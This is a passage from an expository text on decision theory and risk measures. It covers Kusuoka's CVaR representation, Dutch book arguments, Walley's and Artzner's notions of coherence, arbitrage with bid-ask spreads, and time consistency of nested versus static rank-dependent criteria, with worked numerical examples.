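Schmeidler's theorem explains much of the result, because it shows that any such measure is a Choquet integral. Law-invariance then gives the measure a weighting function w, and superadditivity makes w convex. The weighting function of CVaR at level a is flat up to 1 − a, where it has a kink, and then rises in a straight line. Averaging these functions over different levels can produce any convex weighting function, whether it has several kinks or bends smoothly. Wherever w bends upwards at a probability p, the average must put some weight on the level 1 − p. Ben's function p² curves upwards at the same rate everywhere, and the weight on level a has density 2a. For the coin toss for $100, CVaR is zero up to level ½ and 100·(a − ½)/a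 above it. Averaging with density 2a gives $25, which is Ben's value.

Kusuoka's own proof starts from the more general result that, without comonotonic additivity, a law-invariant coherent measure with the Fatou property is the lowest value over a set of mixtures of CVaRs. The minimizing mixture may differ between returns. To show that comonotonic additivity leaves a single mixture, he takes several distributions and constructs returns with those distributions that all rank the states alike. Some mixture equals the measure on the sum of these returns. Its value for each return is at least the measure's, and because both are additive over these returns, their totals are equal. The mixture must therefore agree with the measure on each return. This gives a single mixture for each finite collection of distributions, and a compactness argument extends the result to all distributions.

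The ten equally likely returns do not satisfy Kusuoka's assumption, because each state has a probability of 0.1. Uğurlu (2014), in *On the Coherent Risk Measure Representations in the Discrete Probability Spaces*, characterises the coherent measures on such finite spaces, with and without comonotonic additivity. Here, only the values of w at multiples of 0.1 affect the result. A convex w can bend only at those points, so an average of the ten CVaRs at levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 is enough.

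### Diversification and value-at-risk

Suppose each of two independent loans earns 5 with probability 0.96 and loses 100 otherwise. An investor can put all her money into one loan or half into each.

| | All in one loan | Half in each |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability of any default | 0.04 | 0.0784 |
| Value-at-risk at level 0.05 | 5 | −47.5 |
| CVaR at level 0.05 | −79 | −49.2 |

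Value-at-risk ranks putting everything into one loan above splitting the money between two. A single loan has a less than 5% probability of default, so a default does not affect the 5% quantile, however large the loss. With two loans, the probability of at least one default is above 5%, so the quantile falls to the payoff after a default, even though that default costs only about half as much. CVaR ranks the split higher because it depends on the size of the losses. The single loan has a CVaR of −79 because the worst 5% of its outcomes consists mostly of losing 100.

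Because CVaR depends on the size of the worst losses, a designer who has only a few samples of them will estimate it less reliably than value-at-risk. If the worst of the ten returns is −100 instead of −10, CVaR at level 0.2 falls from −5 to −50, while value-at-risk stays at 0. However, Kusuoka proves that a law-invariant coherent measure that never exceeds value-at-risk at level a never exceeds CVaR at that level either, so CVaR is the least cautious option for a designer who wants such a measure.

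### Improvements that CVaR does not count

CVaR gives no weight to improvements above its quantile. Replacing each of the eight best of the ten returns with a return of 2 lowers the mean from 6.6 to 0.6 but leaves CVaR at level 0.2 at −5, so an agent that maximises CVaR is indifferent between the two policies. Such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that is worse in every state, but it may have no reason to avoid one that is worse in seven states and equal in the other three. Wu and colleagues use CVaR at level 0.05 by default in their experiments, which gives no weight to the best 95% of the return distribution.

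This indifference violates Savage's postulate P3. A higher payoff in the state that pays 20 does not improve the act, yet the agent does not treat that state as impossible, since CVaR would fall if the payoff there fell to −50. CVaR therefore violates both P2 and P3, whereas most alternatives to expected utility violate only P2.

CVaR is an ordinary average of the outcomes in the worst share, so it treats outcomes of −10 and 0 there the same as two outcomes of −5. An agent that maximises CVaR is cautious about the worst fifth of outcomes but indifferent to how they are spread around their average.

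Mixtures of CVaRs correct both defects while remaining coherent and comonotonically additive. Putting some weight on the mean makes w strictly increasing, so raising any return raises the objective. With the equal mixture of the mean and CVaR, the original returns are worth 0.8 and the reduced ones −2.2. Putting some weight on CVaR at level 0.1, which here is the worst return, makes the agent prefer two returns of −5 to one of −10 and one of 0. The designer must then decide how much average return to give up for a better worst case, and Kusuoka's theorem does not constrain this choice.

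## Dutch books and the several meanings of coherence

The agent who gives each horse a capacity of 0.2 and each pair 0.5 values f = (10, 4, 0) and h = (0, 4, 10) at 3.2 each, so she prefers a sure 3.5 to either. If she owns both and swaps each for 3.5, she ends up with 7, but the two acts together would have paid at least 8 whichever horse won. A set of preferences that leads to a sure loss in this way is a *Dutch book*. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1930s that a rational agent's preferences never contain one.

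### A book without a bookmaker

De Finetti imagined an opponent who could hold the agent to any of her stated preferences. An opponent raises side issues, such as what he knows and whether she has a reason to misstate her prices. Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, leave him out. They define a *book* as a finite list of preferences that one agent holds at one time. She finds f₁ at least as good as g₁, f₂ at least as good as g₂, and so on up to fₘ and gₘ, yet in every state s

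f₁(s) + … + fₘ(s) < g₁(s) + … + gₘ(s).

She approves of each replacement of a g with an f, but together they leave her worse off whatever happens. A Dutch book in this sense is an internal inconsistency, whether or not anybody profits from it.

Suppose that there are finitely many states, that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and that every gamble has a *fair price*, a sure amount that she considers exactly as good. Diecidue and Wakker's Theorem 2 states that the following conditions are then equivalent:

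- She ranks gambles by their expected value under some probabilities.
- Her preferences contain no book.
- Her preferences are strictly monotone (she prefers a gamble that pays more in every state) and additive (if f is at least as good as g, then f + h is at least as good as g + h, for every h).

An agent who maximises expected value has no book, because each fⱼ would need at least the expected value of gⱼ, while the f's together would have a lower expected value than the g's. For the converse, suppose that her preferences contain no book. They must be strictly monotone, because finding a gamble at least as good as one that pays more in every state would be a book on its own. Let FP(f) be the fair price of f, and suppose that FP(f + g) were less than FP(f) + FP(g). She considers f as good as FP(f), g as good as FP(g), and the sure amount FP(f + g) as good as f + g. The first items of these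 pairs add up to f + g + FP(f + g), and the second items add up to FP(f) + FP(g) + f + g, which is more in every state, so the three pairs form a book. If FP(f + g) were greater than FP(f) + FP(g), the same pairs in reverse would form one. Fair prices therefore add up for all pairs of gambles, and a monotone rule with this property is an average with fixed weights.

De Finetti emphasised monotonicity, but Diecidue and Wakker, like many others, think the essence of the principle is additivity. The opening example supports their view, because a Dutch book can be made against the agent even though she never prefers a gamble that pays less in every state.

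Additivity is plausible only if payoffs are in units of utility. Suppose Anna maximises the expected square root of her payoff in dollars. She values a $100 bet on heads at $25, and a $100 bet on tails the same. She therefore prefers a sure $30 to either bet, although two payments of $30 total $60 and the two bets together pay a sure $100. An expected utility maximiser's preferences can therefore also form a Dutch book when payoffs are in dollars. Diecidue and Wakker reply that utility is close to linear for moderate stakes, because an added payoff then hardly changes what the agent needs. They cite a 1999 experiment by Reinhard Selten and colleagues with payoffs between −$1 and $3, in which people's treatment of probabilities departed further from linearity than their utility did.

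Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that measuring payoffs in utility from the start creates a problem. The usual way to define utility is through a theorem that represents the agent as an expected utility maximiser. Anyone who relies on that theorem already has an argument for additive probabilities and doesn't need the Dutch book. The Dutch book argument therefore needs an account of utility that doesn't presuppose its conclusion.

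### Roulette, a coin and two urns

One of Diecidue and Wakker's three examples is roulette. A wheel has 37 numbers, and a $1 bet on one of them gains $35 if the number comes up and loses $1 if it does not. Many gamblers do not care which number they bet on but prefer any of these bets to not betting. If a gambler makes all 37 bets, one gains $35 and the other 36 lose $1 each, so she loses $1 whichever number comes up. A Choquet agent also prefers each bet to not betting if she gives every number a capacity above 1/36, because she then values each bet at more than zero.

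The second book uses one coin toss. Let (20, 0) be the gamble that pays $20 on heads and (0, 20) the gamble that pays $20 on tails. An agent who gives each side a capacity of 0.4 values each gamble at $8, so it prefers a sure $9 to either. Choosing the $9 both times gives it $18, while the two gambles together pay $20 whichever side comes up. The agent has the same preferences for any capacity below 0.45 on each side.

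Ellsberg's urns provide the third. With the earlier capacities of 0.5 and 0.4, a $10 bet on the urn with known contents is worth $5 to the agent, and a $12 bet on the unknown urn is worth $4.80. She therefore prefers a $10 bet on red from the known urn to a $12 bet on red from the unknown urn, and she has the same preference for black. Together, the two bets she prefers pay $10 whatever is drawn, which is $2 less than the two she turns down would pay.

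Only the roulette player ends up with less than she started with. The other two agents receive money in every state, though less than they could have had. Diecidue and Wakker regard the roulette preferences as irrational and the coin preferences as natural. They trace all three books to interactions between gambles that pay well in different states. A first roulette bet makes a $35 win possible, while a second only makes it more likely, so the gambler may value the second less. The effect is reversed with the coin because the two gambles hedge each other.

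### Banning only comonotonic books

These interactions cannot occur between comonotonic gambles. Diecidue and Wakker therefore define a *comonotonic book* as a book in which all the gambles, both the f's and the g's, rank the states in the same way. None of the three books qualifies. For instance, bets on 7 and on 12 rank those two numbers in opposite ways.

Their Theorem 6 repeats Theorem 2 with this restriction. An agent with complete and transitive preferences and a fair price for every gamble has no comonotonic book if and only if she ranks gambles by the Choquet integral for some capacity. They call this *Choquet expected value*, which is Choquet expected utility with payoffs already in utility. Most of the earlier proof carries over. If f and g are comonotonic, then f, g, f + g and all the sure amounts are comonotonic with one another, so any failure of additivity for f and g yields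 a comonotonic book. Fair prices are therefore comonotonically additive, which leads to the Choquet integral.

Monotonicity takes an extra step when a gamble f and a better gamble g rank the states differently, because the ban on comonotonic books doesn't directly rule out preferring f to g. Take f = (0, 1) and g = (3, 2). The gamble (1.1, 1.1) pays more than f and less than g in both states, and it is comonotonic with each. Under the ban, the agent must prefer (1.1, 1.1) to f and g to (1.1, 1.1), so by transitivity she prefers g to f. For more states, Diecidue and Wakker repeat such steps, removing one difference in ranking at a time.

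The theorem identifies which Dutch books a Choquet agent can be vulnerable to, but it does not justify her vulnerability. Someone who thinks every such vulnerability is irrational will see no reason to excuse the ones that involve hedges. Diecidue and Wakker write that they consider rank-dependent utility and their weakened principle mainly of descriptive interest.

### Three uses of the word "coherent"

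De Finetti called an agent coherent if no combination of her bets loses for sure. His agent names one price for each gamble and will buy or sell any quantity at that price. If she is coherent, her prices must be expected values, by an argument like the proof of Theorem 2.

Peter Walley's 1991 theory of imprecise probabilities replaces the single price with a buying price and a selling price. The agent's *lower prevision* of a gamble f is the highest price at which she will buy it, and her *upper prevision* is the lowest price at which she will sell it. She does not trade at prices between the two. Selling f amounts to buying −f, so her selling price for f is minus her buying price for −f.

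Walley has two standards for such prices, which Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, set side by side. Let L(X) be the agent's buying price for X. She *avoids sure loss* if, for any gambles X₁, …, Xₙ and stakes s₁, …, sₙ that are not negative, the total

s₁·(X₁ − L(X₁)) + … + sₙ·(Xₙ − L(Xₙ))

is not below zero by some fixed amount in every state. She is *coherent* if this still holds after we subtract one further term, s₀·(X₀ − L(X₀)), for any gamble X₀. The extra term detects a buying price that is lower than her other prices imply.

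An earlier example shows how the two standards differ. Suppose an agent gives each horse a capacity of 0 and each pair 0.6, and uses the Choquet integral as her buying price. She will pay 6 for ten unit bets on "horse 1 or 2" and 3 for five unit bets on "horse 1 or 3". She pays 9 in total and receives (15, 10, 5), which is (10, 5, 0) plus a sure 5. Her prices thus commit her to paying 4 for (10, 5, 0), but its Choquet integral is only 3. She is therefore not coherent in Walley's sense, even though she avoids sure loss.

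The third meaning of coherence comes from Artzner and co-authors' axioms for risk measures. Pelessoni and Vicig (2001), in *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions*, proved that it coincides with Walley's. If payoffs are bounded and sums and multiples of gambles are also available, a criterion ρ, expressed in terms of gains, meets the axioms exactly when ρ(X) is a coherent buying price for X. On such a set of gambles, Walley's coherence reduces to three requirements: the price is never below the worst payoff, doubling a gamble doubles its price, and the price of a sum is at least the sum of the prices.

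De Finetti's coherence also requires ρ(−X) = −ρ(X), so that the buying and selling prices agree. Conditional value-at-risk violates this requirement. At a level of one half, an agent who uses it will pay nothing for a coin toss that yields $100 or $0, and will not sell one for less than $100. Walley's theory permits a gap this wide because his coherent buying prices are the lowest expected values over some set of probabilities. De Finetti's agent is the special case in which the set has only one member.

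### Why a convex capacity prevents the agent from accepting a sure loss

Suppose that an agent with a convex capacity accepts the gambles f₁, …, fₘ because the Choquet integral of each is at least zero. The integral is superadditive for a convex capacity, so

C(f₁ + … + fₘ) ≥ C(f₁) + … + C(fₘ) ≥ 0.

If the gambles together lost at least some amount δ > 0 in every state, monotonicity would make the left-hand side at most −δ. The gambles she accepts therefore cannot together produce a sure loss, however many there are and in whatever order she accepts them, even if she judges each one separately.

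A non-empty core, which is a weaker condition than convexity, is enough to protect her from sure loss. If q is any probability in the core of her capacity, the expected value of a gamble under q is at least its Choquet integral. Every gamble she accepts then has an expected value of at least zero under q, and so does their sum. If the core is empty, she has no such protection. De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda (2008), in *n-Monotone exact functionals*, state the general result that buying prices avoid sure loss if and only if there is a single probability under which every gamble's expected value is at least its price. The roulette player's core is empty because 37 numbers cannot each have a probability above 1/36.

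The result is consistent with the opening example, in which a convex capacity led to a book, because a pessimistic Choquet agent's preferences can form a book even though she never accepts gambles that together lose for sure. The agent in that example preferred a sure 3.5 to f, but she would reject the gamble 3.5 − f, which means receiving 3.5 and paying out f, because she values it at 3.5 − 6.2 = −2.7. Diecidue and Wakker warn against treating a preference for f over g as acceptance of f − g, because this step already assumes additivity.

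### Value-at-risk and a hundred gambles

Value-at-risk does not offer this protection. With 100 equally likely states, an agent can be offered 100 gambles, where gamble i pays −200 in state i and 1 in every other state. Each gamble has only a 1% chance of losing, so its value-at-risk at the 5% level is 1, and an agent who accepts any gamble with a positive value-at-risk accepts it. If she accepts all 100, she loses 101 in every state, because 99 gambles pay 1 and the other loses 200.

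Conditional value-at-risk at the same level rejects each gamble. The worst 5% of outcomes consists of one percentage point at −200 and four at 1, so the value is

(0.01·(−200) + 0.04·1)/0.05 = −39.2.

The core also explains the difference. Value-at-risk at 5% gives a capacity of 1 to every event with a probability above 95%. A probability in its core would have to give 1 to the event "not state i" for every i, and so 0 to each of the 100 states. This is impossible because the probabilities of the states must sum to 1, so the core is empty.

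Pelessoni and Vicig show that value-at-risk need not avoid sure loss, and Vicig's *Financial Risk Measurement with Imprecise Probabilities* (2008) adds that conditions under which it does can be derived. With n equally likely states, a similar Dutch book exists whenever the level is above 1/n. At or below 1/n, value-at-risk is the worst payoff, and an agent who requires a worst payoff of at least zero cannot accept a sure loss.

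In finance, the potential loser may be a regulator who approves positions one at a time and is liable if a firm fails. Pelessoni and Vicig note that the firm, unlike a bookmaker, usually wants to avoid this loss too, because the regulator bears it only when the firm is insolvent. Even without an opponent, a firm could assemble the hundred gambles by accident if its departments each apply a value-at-risk limit.

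The table below compares criteria from earlier sections. The entries for criteria with a level apply when the level is strictly between 0 and 1 and there are enough states.

| Criterion used as a buying price | Coherent for de Finetti | Coherent for Walley and as a risk measure | Avoids sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR | no | yes | yes |
| Worst of two draws (Ben's rule) | no | yes | yes |
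| Lower of two different expected values | no | yes | yes |
| Entropic | no | no | yes |
| Mean minus variance penalty | no | no | yes |
| Best of two draws | no | no | no |
| Value-at-risk | no | no | no |

The entropic and mean-variance criteria avoid sure loss because neither gives a gamble a value above its mean. Avoiding sure loss is a weak standard, since an agent using the mean-variance criterion can still reject a free chance to win money. The entropic criterion fails Walley's coherence for a more defensible reason, which is that its value does not double when the gamble doubles. Pelessoni and Vicig study a class of prices that relaxes this scaling requirement, and point out that someone who must sell a large investment at once may get less per unit than for a small one.

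The best-of-two-draws rule gives each of three equally likely horses a capacity of 5/9. An agent using this rule would pay 0.55 for a unit bet on each horse, spending 1.65 in total to receive a certain payoff of 1.

### Choquet prices in a market with a spread

In a market where everyone can buy and sell at the same price, a Dutch book is an opportunity for *arbitrage*, a profit without risk. Diecidue and Wakker observe that finance commonly treats the absence of arbitrage as a normative requirement. Their Theorem 2 implies that prices meeting this requirement are expected values under some probabilities, which need not be anyone's beliefs.

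Most dealers, however, buy at one price (the bid) and sell at a higher one (the ask). Suppose that a dealer with a convex capacity bids C(f) and asks −C(−f) for every gamble f. Each of her trades then has a Choquet integral of zero, so by the proof above her trades cannot add up to a sure loss, and so no customer can make a sure profit from her.

Her bids also meet a stronger condition, which is that a customer who owns f can't raise more by selling her other bets whose payouts f will cover than by selling f to her directly. De Cooman and colleagues call the most he can raise from such bets the *natural extension* of her bids. They cite Walley's result that this equals the Choquet integral when the capacity v is convex and she bids v(A) for a unit bet on each event A. For example, the owner of f = (10, 4, 0) can sell her four unit bets on "horse 1 or 2" at 0.5 each and six on horse 1 at 0.2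 each. He raises 3.2, and f pays exactly what he owes in every state. No other package raises more, and her bid for f itself is also 3.2.

The dealer with capacities of 0 and 0.6 bids only 3 for (10, 5, 0). Nobody would accept that bid, because the gamble's owner can raise 4 by selling her the fifteen bets described earlier and setting aside 5. He still has no arbitrage, since he gives up (10, 5, 0) in return.

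Comonotonic additivity restricts prices further than the absence of arbitrage does. Consider a share worth X and two options on it with an exercise price of k. The call pays the amount by which X exceeds k, and the put pays the amount by which X falls short of it. Holding the call and owing the put gives X − k in every state. Both positions improve as X rises, so they are comonotonic, and a dealer who uses any Choquet integral has prices that satisfy

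bid for the call − ask for the put = bid for the share − k.

If the share is worth (10, 4, 0) and k is 4, the dealer with capacities of 0.2 and 0.5 bids 1.2 for the call, asks 2 for the put and bids 3.2 for the share. The call bid minus the put ask is then −0.8, and so is the share bid minus k.

Suppose a dealer bids the lower of the expected values under (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). For a share worth (2, 1, 0) and an exercise price of 1, she bids 0.3 for the call, asks 0.4 for the put and bids 1.2 for the share. The left-hand side of the equation is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the right-hand side is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. She still avoids sure loss, because her bids are the lowest expected values over a set of probabilities. The equation therefore tests whether a dealer's prices could come from a capacity, and a dealer who fails it need not be open to arbitrage.

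In *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, Cassese (2023) uses tools from asset pricing to derive models of choice from a condition he also calls coherence. He defines the value of a weighted bundle of acts as the weighted sum of the acts' values. Coherence requires that a bundle have at least as high a value as any other bundle whose utility it matches or exceeds in every state. He proves that this condition characterises subjective expected utility (apart from a possible extra term for acts with unbounded utility) and that weaker versions characterise Choquet expected utility and maxmin expected utility, which takes the lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities. The full condition again assumes additivity, this time in the definition of a bundle's value. Equal shares of f = (10, 4, 0) and h = (0, 4, 10) yield at least 4 in every state, but by Cassese's definition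 the agent with capacities of 0.2 and 0.5 values the bundle at only 3.2.

### Bets taken singly and bets taken together

These arguments assume that the value of a collection of bets is the sum of the values of the bets in it, which Hájek calls the *package principle*. He describes two ways it can fail. Two prizes may each be too small to buy a bus ticket but large enough together. Making one bet may also affect the outcome of another, as when a man bets on an election and on his wife being in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics. Measuring payoffs in utility may resolve the bus ticket case, but it doesn't make the principle acceptable to a rank-dependent agent, for whom two bets can hedge each other even in utility.

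Frank Ramsey, who put forward a Dutch book argument in 1926, offered a reading that does not rely on losing money. He thought that an agent who is open to a Dutch book would choose differently depending on how someone presented the same options. Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt develop this idea and treat the sure loss as a dramatic illustration of inconsistent evaluations. An agent is inconsistent in this sense if she values f + h at 9 when she sees it as one act and at 6.4 when she sees it as two, but not if she always adds up her holdings first and values only the total.

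No series of trades can take such an agent from her starting position to one that is worse in every state, as long as her information stays the same. Suppose that her preferences over total positions are complete, transitive and strictly monotone, and that she starts with w₀. She accepts a trade only if the resulting position is at least as good as her current one. Her trades take her through positions w₁, …, wₙ, each at least as good as the one before, so by transitivity wₙ is at least as good as w₀. If wₙ were worse than w₀ in every state, strict monotonicity would make her strictly prefer w₀, which is a contradiction.

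The proof does not use additivity, so it applies to all the Choquet agents in this section. In the opening example, the agent holds f and h, whose sum is worth 9 to her. Swapping f for 3.5 would leave her with (3.5, 7.5, 13.5), which is worth 6.7, so she refuses. Even an agent who uses value-at-risk avoids a sure loss if she applies it to her whole position. Offered the hundred gambles one at a time, she accepts four, which gives her a value-at-risk of 4. She declines a fifth because it would raise the probability of a large loss to 5% and lower her value-at-risk to −196. The four she accepted are still a bad bargain, since they give her a 4% chance of losing 197 and a gain of at most 4.

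A bookmaker therefore cannot always profit from a Dutch book that exists in an agent's preferences. The preferences in the book all start from the same initial position, but an agent who trades considers each new trade from the position the last one left her in. If her preferences were additive, this difference would not matter, because what she already holds would never affect her choice.

An agent who evaluates her whole position can still miss a sure gain. If she assigns a capacity of 0.4 to each side of a coin, she values the bets (12, −10) and (−10, 12) at −1.2 each. If someone offers her the bets one at a time and she considers only the current offer, she refuses both, although together they pay a sure 2. If she knew about both offers in advance, she could plan to accept the pair.

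Expected-utility agents, like rank-dependent ones, can face a conflict between what is best at each choice and what is best overall. Hájek recounts a case that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published in 2004, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and will expel Eve from the Garden if she takes infinitely many of them. Eve wants above all to stay and, after that, to eat as much as possible. Taking each piece is better than leaving it, but taking them all is worse than taking none. The conflict comes from the infinite number of choices, so expected utility does not remove it.

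The guarantee for an agent who evaluates her whole position depends on her using the same ranking of positions throughout. If she learns something between two trades, she may judge w₁ at least as good as w₀ by her old ranking and w₂ at least as good as w₁ by her new one. Transitivity applies only within a single ranking, so w₂ could be worse than w₀ in every state.

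## Why a rank-dependent plan can reverse when information arrives

New information can change an agent's ranking of acts even if she updates every probability correctly. Suppose four states are equally likely and the agent maximises CVaR at level 0.5, the average of the worse half of the outcomes. She compares two acts, X and Y. Before the outcome of either act is realised, she will learn whether the true state is among the first two or the last two.

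| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Value at the start | Value given state 1 or 2 | Value given state 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 20 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

At the start, the worse half of X consists of 0 and 8, which average 4, and the worse half of Y consists of 1 and 1, so she prefers X. If she learns that the state is 1 or 2, the worse half of what remains is 0 for X and 1 for Y. If she learns that it is 3 or 4, the worse half is 8 for X and 10 for Y. She prefers Y in both cases, so she can predict at the start that she will change her mind.

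The reversal occurs because learning which pair of states contains the true state changes how much of each pair counts as "worst" for Y. For X, the worse half of the whole distribution consists of the worse state from each pair, so the same states count before and after the agent learns the pair, and X's initial value is the average of 0 and 8. For Y, the worse half consists of both states in the first pair, so the payoff of 10 adds nothing to Y's initial value. That payoff becomes Y's entire value if she learns that the state is 3 or 4. If half of each pair had counted from the start, Y would have been worth 5.5, and she would have preferred it throughout.

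### Three requirements that together imply independence

CVaR is not unusual in this respect. Any agent who violates independence must give up at least one of the following requirements.

- *Dynamic consistency*: the plan that she judges best at the start is still the best in her judgement when its later steps arrive.
- *Consequentialism*: once she has learned something, her preferences depend only on the payoffs and probabilities that remain possible. She ignores the states that she can now rule out.
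- *Indifference to staging*: she cares about the overall probability of each payoff, but not about how many steps the uncertainty takes to resolve.

Suppose an agent will face a choice between lotteries P and Q with probability λ, and will otherwise receive R. If she is indifferent to staging, she values a plan to choose P the same as the mixture "P with probability λ, otherwise R", and likewise for Q. If she is a consequentialist, she will rank P and Q when she reaches the choice as if R had never been possible. Dynamic consistency requires her plan to agree with that later ranking. She must therefore prefer the mixture with P to the mixture with Q exactly when she prefers P to Q, which is the independence axiom.

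The argument for acts is similar. *Iterated Expectations under Rank-Dependent Expected Utility and Model Consistency* (Stomper and Vierø, 2015) notes that dynamic consistency and consequentialism imply Savage's sure-thing principle if the agent may learn of any event.

The conflict is clear if the agent can wait and choose between X and Y after learning whether the state is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. Her best plan is to take X in states 1 and 2 and Y in states 3 and 4. This plan pays (0, 20, 10, 10), which is worth 5 to her at the start. But if she learns that the state is 1 or 2, she will prefer Y's certain 1 to X's 0 or 20. She therefore ends up with Y's payoffs in every state, which were worth only 1 to her at the start.

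Her plan for states 1 and 2 also depends on what she would receive in states 3 and 4. If those states both pay 10, she plans to take X, because (0, 20, 10, 10) is worth 5 and (1, 1, 10, 10) is worth 1. If they pay 0 and 100, she plans to take Y, because (0, 20, 0, 100) is worth 0 and (1, 1, 0, 100) is worth 0.5. Once she learns that the state is 1 or 2, a consequentialist makes the same choice whatever states 3 and 4 would have paid, so she must depart from her plan in one of these cases.

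An agent who recalculates CVaR after each piece of news gives up dynamic consistency. She can keep it by giving up consequentialism, in which case she carries on with X in states 1 and 2 because states 3 and 4 would have paid 10. Stomper and Vierø cite a 1998 paper in which Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker accept that abandoning separability between events makes forgone payoffs relevant. This is a real drawback, because two agents with the same beliefs, tastes and remaining options may then choose differently because of something that can no longer happen. The agent can reply that her plan was good because it took those states into account while they were still possible.

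### Applying the criterion at every stage

The last option is to give up indifference to staging. The agent can calculate CVaR for each pair of states and then apply CVaR again to the two results. For X, the results are 0 and 8, and the worse half is 0. For Y, they are 1 and 10, and the worse half is 1. The agent now prefers Y at the start and continues to prefer Y whatever it learns.

A *static* criterion applies once to the total payoff, whereas a *nested* one applies at each stage to the value of what follows. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, divide work on risk-sensitive learning along these lines and warn that optimising a static criterion leads to time-inconsistent solutions. They call a criterion *time-consistent* if, whenever two sequences of payoffs agree up to some date and one is at least as good as the other from then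 on, it is also at least as good now. Static CVaR violates this condition in the four-state example, because it ranks Y higher at the later date in every case but lower at the start.

Cheridito, Delbaen and Kupper (2004), in *Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures for Bounded Discrete-Time Processes*, express time consistency as the requirement that calculating the value directly gives the same number as calculating it backwards in two steps. Cheridito and Kupper (2010), in *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time*, show that in discrete time every time-consistent monetary criterion (one that is monotone and counts sure amounts at face value) is a nested composition of one-step criteria.

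The nested agent can become far more cautious than you would expect from the chosen level. CVaR at level a can multiply the probability of bad events by up to 1/a, and this can happen again at every stage, so the factor can reach 1/aⁿ over n stages. At level 0.5, it can reach 1,024 over ten stages. Over two stages it can reach 4, which is enough to put all the probability on one of four equally likely states, so the nested values of X and Y are their lowest payoffs.

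Her ranking also depends on how the information arrives. If she learned the true state all at once, she would prefer X, by 4 to 1. If she learns the pair first and the state later, she prefers Y, although the states, probabilities and payoffs are the same. Splitting one time step of a simulation into two could therefore change which policy is best without changing the distribution of returns.

### Iterated valuation under rank-dependent utility

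An agent who maximises expected utility avoids this problem, because the average of her conditional values is always the value she started with. Stomper and Vierø asked when rank-dependent utility has a similar property. Suppose that the agent will learn whether a good event G or a bad event B has occurred. With V_G and V_B for her values after learning this, the equation she would need is

RDU = w(P(G))·V_G + [1 − w(P(G))]·V_B.

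Stomper and Vierø define the later values using a fixed *benchmark*, an act whose payoffs the agent imagines in the states she has ruled out. She remains a consequentialist because the benchmark doesn't depend on what her actual choice would have paid in those states. They also require her later preferences to follow rank-dependent utility, possibly with a different weighting function. They assume that the compared acts are comonotonic, each event contains at least two states, at least four outcomes differ in value, and w is strictly increasing.

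They prove that the equation holds only if both every payoff on G is at least as good as every payoff on B and the benchmark has the best possible outcome on G and the worst on B. An agent who learns B must therefore imagine that she has missed the best outcome, and an agent who learns G must imagine that she has escaped the worst.

For example, Ben squares the probability of getting at least a given payoff, and he faces the act (0, 4, 8, 20) on four equally likely states. His decision weights, from the worst payoff to the best, are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so the act is worth 4. If he learns that the payoff is 8 or 20, the 3 to 1 ratio of the last two weights gives a value of 11. If he learns that it is 0 or 4, the 7 to 5 ratio of the first two weights gives 5/3. The weights on 8 and 20 sum to ¼, so the total is ¼·11 + ¾·(5/3) = 4, which matches the act's original value.

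To get this result, Ben must give a 50% chance of the better payoff a weight of 5/12 in the bad pair but 1/4 in the good pair. If he instead squared the 50% separately in each pair, giving a weight of 1/4 both times, the bad pair would be worth 1 and the whole act would be worth 3.5.

Stomper and Vierø treat the benchmark as a fixed part of the agent's preferences, but a benchmark that suits one piece of information does not suit others. The equation also fails for information that mixes good and bad payoffs, such as the pairs of states for X. They conclude that their result amounts to an impossibility theorem for iterated valuation under rank-dependent utility. The result applies to weighting functions in general but not to every one, because with w(p) = p the agent maximises expected utility and the equation holds for every split.

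### Comonotonic additivity and time consistency

Delbaen (2019), in *Commonotonicity and Time Consistency for Lebesgue Continuous Monetary Utility Functions*, shows that a nested criterion is almost never rank-dependent with respect to any single capacity over all the states. In the following example, a fair coin is tossed, and if it comes up tails, a further draw is high with probability ¾ and low otherwise. All values are CVaR at level 0.5.

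| Act | Heads | Tails, high | Tails, low | Value given heads | Value given tails | Nested value | Static value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| K | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| J + K | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

J and K are comonotonic, and their static values add up. Their nested values do not, because J and K are each worth 0 but J + K is worth 1. Once the coin has landed, J is worth 1 on heads and 0 on tails, while K is worth 0 on heads and 1 on tails. These intermediate values hedge each other, even though the acts themselves do not. No single capacity over the whole set of outcomes can therefore represent the nested criterion. The nested criterion also gives J + K a higher value than the static one does, so nesting does not always lower an act's value.

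Delbaen's proof generalises the example. For any two bounded acts f and g that depend only on the first stage, he constructs two comonotonic acts. After the first stage, these acts have values f and g, and their sum has value f + g. By time consistency, the two acts and their sum have the same initial values as f, g and f + g. A comonotonically additive criterion must therefore be additive for f and g, even if they hedge each other.

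The theorem has five conditions, stated here for gains:

- The criterion is coherent in the sense of Artzner and colleagues, and *relevant*, meaning that a possible loss with no possible gain always has a negative value.
- After the first stage, enough randomness remains to divide any event that is still possible into less likely ones.
- The criterion is time-consistent.
- It is comonotonically additive.
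- It is *Lebesgue continuous*, so if uniformly bounded payoffs converge in probability, their values converge too.

The agent therefore values first-stage acts at their expectation under some probability Q. Q can differ from the original probability P, but both must assign probability zero to the same events.

The second stage can still be rank-dependent. In Delbaen's example, the first stage reveals a number α between 0 and 1, and the agent then uses the weighting function p to the power 1 + α. The agent's initial value is the average of the results over α, so the agent is cautious about what happens after α is revealed but neutral towards α itself. In continuous time there may be no such last stage. Delbaen proves that if randomness of this kind remains at every moment before the end, and everything known at the end follows from what the agent learned earlier, the criterion must be an expectation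 throughout.

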